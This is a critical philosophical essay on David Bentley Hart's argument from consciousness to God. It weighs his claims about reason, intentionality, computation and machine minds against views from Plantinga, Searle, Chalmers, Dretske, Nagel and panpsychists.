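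Hart replies that learning of this kind needs abstract concepts from the start. In his 2017 review he says that we must already have a concept of resemblance to notice that two things are alike, and that the concepts of Euclidean geometry allow us to recognise their imperfect counterparts in nature. He is right that a mind with no prior way of sorting things could not learn anything, but that prior ability need not be a concept. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to fly towards whichever of two colours matched one they had just seen. The bees then matched black-and-white patterns they had not seen in training. They responded to sameness, probably without using a concept of it.

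Another reply is that abstract thought is a by-product of language, which helped our ancestors to cooperate and plan. According to Hart, Dennett dismisses talk of by-products, but other materialists can use this reply. Hart thinks it only moves the difficulty to language, which already depends on concepts. On page 189 of the 2013 book he mentions the "triadic" structure of language, in which a sign stands for something only through an interpretation. In 2017 he argues that primitive forerunners of language are logically impossible, because every attempt to describe one tacitly relies on the resources of full language.

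This goes too far. After a school for deaf children opened in Managua in 1977, the pupils, who had no common sign language, developed one from the gestures they used at home. Later groups of children gave it a more regular grammar. Their history shows that people can communicate with a system that is still acquiring its grammar, so it is hard to see why earlier and simpler stages of language would be logically impossible. It doesn't show how the human brain evolved, because these children already had modern brains. Hart's more modest point is still a good one, because a theory that explains concepts by language needs some other explanation of how the first signs came to mean anything.

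### The roses in the garden

Hart's argument from reason builds on his contrast between logical steps and brain events. If chemistry and voltage are enough to produce each event in the brain, the meaning of a thought seems to make no difference to what a person thinks next, so nobody would believe a conclusion because it followed from the premises.

One of his examples is a syllogism:

1. All the roses in my garden are red.
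2. I am looking at a rose in my garden.
3. So the rose I am looking at is red.

Hart thinks that to follow this, you must understand categories such as "rose", "red" and "garden", and know that some roses are not red and some garden plants are not roses. No physical description of your brain includes any of that.

A critic can reply by replacing the important words with nonsense. All the tibs in my lorp are fenny; I am looking at a tib in my lorp; so the tib I am looking at is fenny. You can tell that this is valid without any idea what a tib is. The conclusion follows from the form of the sentences alone, and a physical process can respond to form. (Computers are the obvious example.)

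The nonsense version shows that Hart requires too much when he makes the argument's validity depend on knowledge of roses. But you still need to understand "all" and "so", and you cannot learn from the form whether the first premise is true or whether the plant in front of you is a rose. Making a valid step is also different from seeing that it is valid, and Hart is mainly interested in the second.

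Even so, understanding cannot always come before an inference. In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a further premise, that the conclusion follows from them. The tortoise then demands another premise about that one, and so on for ever. At some point a reasoner must draw the conclusion without first having another thought that justifies doing so, and a well-organised brain might be able to do that.

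### Grounds and causes

C. S. Lewis gave a well-known version of the argument from reason in *Miracles* (1947). Elizabeth Anscombe criticised it at a meeting in Oxford the next year. She argued that explaining what caused someone to believe a conclusion does not compete with giving the reasons for it, because the two answer different questions. You find out whether an argument is valid by examining the argument, not the history of the person who gives it.

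Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition and distinguished two senses of "because". "Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster" gives a cause, while "Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up" gives a ground for believing that he is ill, since staying in bed did not make him ill. But a ground that plays no part in producing a belief cannot be the reason someone holds it. You might have excellent evidence that your train will be late and believe it only because you always expect the worst. Grounds must therefore be able to act as causes, and Anscombe's distinction does not explain how.

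Materialists usually answer that the same brain event can both make you conclude that the rose is red and be your grasp of the premises. Hart could reply with an example from Dretske, in which a soprano sings a high note and shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant something else. If thoughts are brain events, their meaning may likewise be irrelevant to their effects.

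Dretske's own answer appeals to how the system came to be as it is. The voltage in the frog's cells explains why its tongue moves now, but the cells are connected to the tongue because their firing used to indicate flies. What the state indicates therefore helps explain its effects, whereas the meaning of the soprano's words does not help explain theirs. Similarly, learning could shape a person's brain to move from the premises about the roses to the conclusion because such steps lead from truths to truths. I find this persuasive as an account of how meaning could matter in a physical world, but it depends on the teleosemantic theory of what the states mean. The argument from reason is therefore less independent of the argument from intentionality than Hart's listing them separately suggests.

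Esse Quam Videri, a contributor to an online philosophy forum, reads Hart as making a different argument, that every explanation presupposes standards of truth and validity, so nobody can explain those standards as products of processes that lack them. A scientist must use reason to explain reasoning, just as opticians use their eyes to study eyes. The scientist can still explain how people came to reason well without claiming that brains made the rules of logic valid.

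In 2013 Hart dismissed Benjamin Libet's experiments, which some people take to show that conscious decisions do not cause our actions. Libet asked volunteers to flick a wrist whenever they felt the urge, and to note the position of a fast-moving clock hand when they first became aware of the urge. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), he reports that a change in the brain's electrical activity, the "readiness potential", began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, while awareness came only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet thought that this left time for a conscious veto, and so did not exclude free will. In 2016 Hart wrote, without naming Libet, that materialists look for moments when the inner controller seems "asleep at the controls" and wrongly suppose that these establish a mechanistic view of the mind. Later research has weakened the original interpretation of the experiments.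 Aaron Schurger proposed that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that people with no reason to move at a particular time tend to move when it crosses a threshold. Averaging many recordings aligned to the moment of movement would then produce a gradual rise, even if no decision had been made when the rise began. Patrick Haggard, who worked with Libet, says that Schurger has "blown open" our understanding of the readiness potential, according to Big Questions Online's *Can Neuroscientists Measure Free Will?* (2017). In another version of the experiment, described in Scientific American's *How a Flawed Experiment "Proved" That Free Will Doesn't Exist*, the potential appeared even before participants saw the images that told them which button to press. A wrist movement that people make for no particular reason is also a poor test of whether reasons can lead us to act.

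### Could evolution produce reliable reasoning?

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that naturalists who believe in evolution have no right to trust their own reasoning. Natural selection favours useful behaviour, he says, and false beliefs can produce useful behaviour. He imagines a prehistoric man who wants a tiger to eat him but runs away from every tiger he sees, because he thinks it unlikely to eat him and hopes to find one that is more likely to. If selection does not favour true beliefs as such, the probability that our minds are reliable, given naturalism and evolution, is either low or unknown. A naturalist who accepts this has a reason to doubt every human belief, including naturalism.

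Hart's argument is related to Plantinga's but different. Plantinga allows for the sake of argument that evolution could produce creatures with beliefs, and asks whether those beliefs would be true. Hart doubts that evolution could produce abstract thought at all, and adds that such thought would have given no advantage for selection to favour.

The example of the man and the tiger is less convincing when one considers the rest of his life. He must also eat, avoid cliffs and raise children, and a set of false beliefs and strange desires that led him to do all of this successfully would be extraordinary. A teleosemanticist can go further and argue that, if beliefs get their content from what they successfully tracked, a population whose simplest beliefs had always been false is hardly possible.

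This argument defends everyday beliefs better than it defends mathematics or philosophy, which gave our ancestors no advantage. Naturalists reply that traits selected for one use often acquire others. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any flew. Reading is an even clearer case. The human brain cannot have evolved for it, because writing is only about five thousand years old and most people could not read until recently. Yet when people learn to read, a region on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere comes to respond strongly to written words. Stanislas Dehaene argues that learning to read takes over brain tissue that originally recognised objects. This answers Hart's objection that selection could not have favoured abstract thought directly.

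A borrowed ability could still be unreliable, so a naturalist also needs some way to check it. Astronomers checked Le Verrier's reasoning by looking for the planets he predicted. In 1846 he calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. He later used the same kind of reasoning to propose a planet, Vulcan, that would explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers never found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit without it. Plantinga can object that we use reason to carry out such checks, so they cannot establish that reason is reliable. But a theist who argues that God made our minds reliable has to rely on reason in the same way.

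## What Hart concludes about computers and about God

The usual materialist answer to the argument from reason is the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is the rule-governed processing of symbols or signals. Hart contrasts the logical order of thoughts with the causal order of brain events, but one process can have both, as when a calculator adds 2 and 3. In binary these are 10 and 11, and the circuit uses a high voltage for each 1 and a low one for each 0. In the rightmost column, a component gives a high voltage if exactly one of its two inputs is high, which yields 1. In the next column both inputs are high, so the same kind of component yields 0, while an AND gate, whose output is high only if both inputs are high, carries a 1 into the third column. The answer is 101, or 5.

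Physics determines every voltage in a computer, but its arithmetic is still correct because engineers arranged the parts so that their causes and effects match the rules of arithmetic. Engineers can do the same for logic. Metanexus' *Materialism, Mind, and Meaning* explains that logicians have proved that, in certain systems, rules that refer only to the form of symbols lead from true statements only to other true statements. According to the computational theory, the brain is this sort of machine, arranged by evolution and learning instead of engineers. The essay concedes that the theory does not explain felt experience.

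### The clock hand and the printed word

Hart replies, at around pages 217 to 223 of the 2013 book, that the calculator does not add. People add by using it. On page 219, which Henebury quotes, he compares software with the minute hand of a clock, which has no idea how late it is, and with the printed word "pelican", which knows nothing about birds. The printed word has only derived intentionality, a meaning it owes to the people who write and read it. Hart makes the same point about televisions as about cameras in the passage that Mars Hill Audio reprints. A television can show you a football match, but it does not watch the match. The argument runs like this:

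1. A computer's states have meaning only because people give it to them.
2. So a physical process counts as computation only because minds interpret it that way.
3. Nothing that depends on minds can explain how there come to be minds.
4. So computation cannot explain mind.

The AND gate supports the first premise because nothing in the silicon determines whether a low voltage stands for 0 or 1. If you decide that it stands for 1, the same gate becomes an "OR gate", whose output is 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1.

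Searle had already made a similar argument. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese characters to one another. People outside receive sensible answers to their questions, but Searle understands no Chinese. He concluded that following rules about the form of symbols is not enough for understanding. He later added that whether something is following such rules depends on how an observer interprets it. A wall, he argued, has so many moving molecules that, on some interpretation, it is running a word processor.

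Hart takes the more radical position in *Reality Minus*, his 2022 review for The New Atlantis of David Chalmers's book *Reality+*. He says that a program is no more inside a computer than a story is in the ink, paper and glue of a book, and that what happens in the machine is not computation until someone reads the result. This goes too far. The adder will produce 4 if you give it 1 and 3 instead of 2 and 3, whether or not anyone is looking. The molecules in a wall match a program only after someone has chosen an interpretation to fit what they happened to do. The adder therefore has a real causal structure that the wall lacks, even if people decide what its voltages stand for.

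A materialist can also reject the first premise by arguing that some machines have meanings of their own. A robot vacuum cleaner builds a map of your flat and uses it to avoid the stairs. If the map is wrong, the robot falls down them, however anyone interprets its memory. Metanexus appeals to Millikan's theory of biological functions, on which a brain state could have the function of representing something without any designer having assigned it. The robot is a harder case because its makers wanted it to avoid stairs, but that does not show that the purpose isn't now its own. Hart believes that human minds receive their powers from God, and he does not think this makes our thoughts any less ours. He would say that God gives living things an inner nature, whereas engineers only impose an arrangement on inert parts. The clock hand example does not establish this difference between organisms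 and artefacts.

The obvious objection is that single neurons do not understand anything either, so if mindless parts rule out a mind in a computer, they also rule out one in a brain. This objection is effective against Searle, who thinks that brains produce minds through their biology and so must explain what neurons have that chips lack. It does not refute Hart, who agrees that neurons by themselves could not produce a mind, but it does show that his argument about computers is the same as his argument about matter. If a mind can nevertheless act through neurons, Hart needs a further reason why it could not act through silicon. The reason he gave in 2022 is that we have only ever found minds in living organisms. This is evidence, but Psyche dismisses the same kind of evidence in the 2024 dialogue when materialists appeal to correlations between mind and brain.

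Chalmers tries to settle the matter with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. You behave as before and still say that you are conscious, and Chalmers thinks it implausible that your experience would be fading as the surgery went on. Hart calls the procedure "a very slow process of suicide" and predicts derangement, then collapse. He does not say whether he means that no chip could do everything a neuron does, or that you would collapse even if every chip sent exactly the signals its neuron would have sent. The first claim may be right, but it is a point about engineering. If the second is right, something other than those signals must have been controlling your muscles.

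### From a theory of mind to a verdict on machines

*The Experience of God* (2013) treats the computer mainly as a failed model of the human mind. *The Illusionist* (2017) still targets Dennett's theory of people, but it also names the mistake of seeing minds in machines the "Narcissan fallacy", after Narcissus, who fell in love with his own reflection. Hart argues that a computer is a very versatile abacus, and that its programmers and users mistake their own intelligence, reflected on the screen, for somebody else's. By 2024 he had extended his denial of machine minds to every possible machine. In the opening of *All Things Are Full of Gods* printed by The Lamp, the character Psyche concludes that no machine has ever been conscious or capable of thought, and that none ever will be.

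The argument from derived intentionality sets no limit on what machines can do. Hart said in 2022 that computers work so well because they have no need to understand or judge anything. Impressive results are therefore what he should expect, and they cannot refute him. They do not confirm his view either, since a machine that did understand might produce the same results. *One to Zero*, a review of the 2024 book in The New Atlantis, quotes the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Matteo Colombo, who say that the computational theory gains plausibility as AI researchers build systems "that exhibit mental capacities". Hart would deny that any system has yet exhibited a mental capacity.

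But Hart has also made claims about what computers can do. In *Reality Minus* he says that no algorithm could simulate the mind's openness to novelty, including its ability to revise its basic concepts. In the 2024 book, Hermes argues from the mathematics of compression. A short rule, such as "print these twenty digits a thousand times", can replace a repetitive sequence but not a random one. Hermes says that the letters of *Anna Karenina* are random in this sense, although their meaning is exact, so no algorithm could capture the novel. The reviewer infers that a language model, which works by predicting the next word, can produce only cliché or gibberish.

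The mathematics does not support this. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that each letter of ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information, whereas letters and spaces picked at random would carry almost five. Prose, including Tolstoy's, is therefore highly compressible. If you shuffled the letters of *Anna Karenina*, they would become much less predictable and mean nothing. Language models also do not have to choose the most likely word every time, and usually draw at random from a range of likely ones.

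Results in mathematics also bear on Hart's claim about novelty. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. In 2022 Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* that their program AlphaTensor had found a method that takes 47, for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1. If "novelty" means a new and correct idea that people had failed to find, an algorithm has now produced one. Hart could reply that he meant the experience of discovery, but then no mathematical result could support or refute his claim.

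One can doubt that machines are conscious without sharing Hart's metaphysics. The neuroscientist Anil Seth does so in *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (January 2026). Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, particularly on how a body regulates and sustains itself. He also argues that a brain, unlike a computer, has no software separable from its hardware. Hart made a similar point in 2022 when he listed the enzymes, synapses and myelin that a circuit diagram leaves out. But Seth expects biology to help explain consciousness, and his reasons allow for a conscious artificial system if it is alive in the relevant way. Hart's reasons rule this out, because he thinks no arrangement of physical parts could be enough for consciousness.

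### From mind to God

Chapter 4 ends on page 237 with God as "infinite consciousness, which is identical to infinite being". Hart gets there in stages, some of which he develops only in chapter 5:

1. No physical explanation of mind is possible.
2. So mind is more basic than matter.
3. All thought aims at truth as such, and so presupposes that reality is intelligible without limit.
4. A reality that is intelligible without limit must come from an unlimited intelligence.
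5. That intelligence is God, in whom consciousness and being are one.

Even if the first claim is true, the second does not follow. Chalmers is a property dualist, who thinks that brains have experiential properties as well as physical ones and that basic laws of nature connect the two. On this view, mind and matter are equally basic, and the connecting laws no more require a God than gravity does. Hart's 2022 dispute with Chalmers is mostly about silicon brains and hardly addresses property dualism. Hart could ask why such laws exist, but one can ask that about every law of nature, so his argument would no longer depend on consciousness in particular.

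Panpsychists hold that even the simplest physical things have rudimentary experience. In 2017 Hart objected that this only moves the puzzle down to atoms. That is unfair to panpsychists who treat experience as basic, since they are not trying to derive it from anything else. They face a different problem, which William James described in 1890. If you give each of twelve people one word of a sentence, nobody is thinking the whole sentence, and it is just as hard to see how billions of tiny experiences could add up to yours. Hart's emphasis on the unity of consciousness would be much more effective here. Psyche, a speaker in Hart's 2024 dialogue, admits that the difference between objective and subjective does not by itself rule out hidden mental properties in matter.

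Hart is closer to the panpsychists than his criticism suggests. According to Theology Commons' *The Compatibility of Christianity with Panpsychism, Part 2* (2025), Hart describes his own view as a non-naturalistic panpsychism. In *Galileo's Error*, Philip Goff presents panpsychism as a spiritual alternative to theism. But in *Why a Panpsychist Should Adopt Theism*, Leidenhag finds a deep agreement between panpsychism and theism, and thinks Goff should have described a panpsychist cosmos that God created. So panpsychism is compatible with God, but a panpsychist needs some further reason to believe in God.

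Thomas Nagel's *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) is the most awkward alternative for Hart because Nagel accepts so much of his criticism. Nagel agrees that materialism cannot account for consciousness, reason or value, and suggests that nature has a built-in tendency to produce them. But he is an atheist and thinks this purpose belongs to nature itself. Thomas Aquinas would have answered that something without a mind can aim at a goal only if a mind directs it, as an archer directs an arrow. Hart needs a principle like this to get from purpose to God, and Nagel has no reason to grant it. McGinn's view blocks the inference even earlier, since matter might produce mind in a way humans will never understand.

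LaRock and Jones, who defend theism in *Arguing from Consciousness to God's Existence via Lowe's Dualism*, acknowledge that physicalism has several other competitors, including dual-aspect theory, on which the mental and the physical are two sides of one reality. They add that all these theories, including theism, have serious flaws.

### Truth as an infinite end

Hart's argument about truth distinguishes his view from these alternatives more than the failure of materialism does. In the part of chapter 5 that Secretorum reproduces, he starts with desire. You want money for what it will buy, and you want those things for comfort or prestige, which you want because you hope to be happy. Hart thinks every such series ends in the transcendentals, the ideals of truth, goodness and beauty that medieval philosophers regarded as aspects of being itself. Thought has the same structure. You can take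 an interest in a particular fact only because you already have a general desire to know the truth, and no finite piece of knowledge satisfies that desire.

Many people do love truth for its own sake, and a good account of the mind should include this. But Hart's conclusion is much stronger. Even if every desire leads to some final end, they need not all lead to the same one, just as every road may end somewhere without all roads ending in the same town. A final end also need not exist. Le Verrier searched for a specific planet, Vulcan, that did not exist.

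On pages 233 and 234, which Coyne reproduces on Why Evolution Is True, Hart draws on Bernard Lonergan, a Canadian Jesuit who argued that if reality is completely intelligible, God exists. Hart says that anyone who believes reality is inexhaustibly intelligible must also believe, knowingly or not, that it comes from an inexhaustible intelligence. He gave a reason in 2016, when he asked what an idea could be except "the expression of a rational intentionality". On this view, completely intelligible things are like ideas, so they must come from a mind.

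This argument has two gaps. First, scientists have to proceed as if the question in front of them has an answer, but they need not believe that every possible question has one. Hart accuses naturalists of turning a rule of inquiry into a doctrine about reality, and here he comes close to doing the same. Second, something can be knowable without anyone knowing it, just as a glass can be breakable without anyone ever breaking it. The rings of a fossil tree recorded wet and dry years long before anybody could read them, and they could do so without expressing an idea. Hart himself did not treat the argument as conclusive. In 2016 he said he found Lonergan's version convincing "better than half the time".

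The final step, that God's consciousness is identical with God's being, depends on Hart's earlier defense of divine simplicity, the doctrine that God has no parts (pages 134 to 142). If God is simple, God's knowing and God's existing cannot be distinct. Chapter 5 adds bliss, so that the three Sanskrit terms around which the book is organized name a single act (pages 248 and 249). But the doctrine of simplicity cannot establish that such a God exists. For that, Hart relies mainly on the argument that everything finite owes its existence to something else, which would be just as strong if nobody had ever been conscious.

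When Hart set out his "theistic idealism" in 2016, he proposed reversing the usual question to ask about "the place of nature within mind". He also said that in one sense "the mind is God", since it strives to become infinite consciousness. Theology Commons objects from a Christian standpoint that this view loses the distinction between Creator and creature, and Coyne, an atheist, calls Hart's position in the 2013 book a form of pantheism. Hart answered in 2016 that he leans less towards the schools that regard the distinction as ultimately unreal than towards Ramanuja, the medieval Hindu philosopher who taught that individual selves depend wholly on God but remain real and distinct. This makes his intentions clear, but he does not explain how a mind can be a "restricted instance" of God's own act of knowing and still belong to someone other than God.

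### Tolstoy and the gaps

In The New Republic, Coyne calls the book a sophisticated version of the "God of the gaps", the practice of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. He also complains that Hart at times seems to say that consciousness and beauty are God, which would make his God impossible to disprove. Coyne says he could just as well identify God with his enjoyment of a good Havana cigar.

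Hart answers the charge about gaps in chapter 6, *Illusion and Reality*, where he criticises the Intelligent Design movement for the same practice Coyne has in mind. He says that looking for God among the causes in nature is like looking for Tolstoy among the characters of *Anna Karenina*. Tolstoy is not in the story, but all of it exists because of him. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Hart's God is an extra force that pushes atoms around. It also weakens the argument from consciousness, because Tolstoy created the trains as much as he created Anna. If God relates to the world in that way, a complete physical explanation of the mind would not threaten theism, and the lack of one is no special evidence for it.

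Near the end of the book, Hart says that people who want experimental proof of God should try contemplative prayer, with patience and constancy. Coyne asks how an unbeliever could pray with "the equanimity of faith", and whether the many people who prayed ardently and then lost their faith count as evidence against God. Hart's test has no clear way to fail, since one can always say that someone who found nothing did not persevere.

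Hart is more candid about his arguments than his tone suggests. On pages 294 and 295 he admits that his judgements follow largely from "a kind of primal stance toward reality", which includes trust in reason. He thinks nobody can be rationally certain of anything if materialism is true, so he has already presumed part of his conclusion by assuming that what seems logical to him must be true. He still thinks his side is stronger, because worldviews can be compared for consistency and he considers naturalism among the most irrational ever devised. But most materialists trust reason as much as he does, and they would deny that materialism gives them any cause to doubt it.
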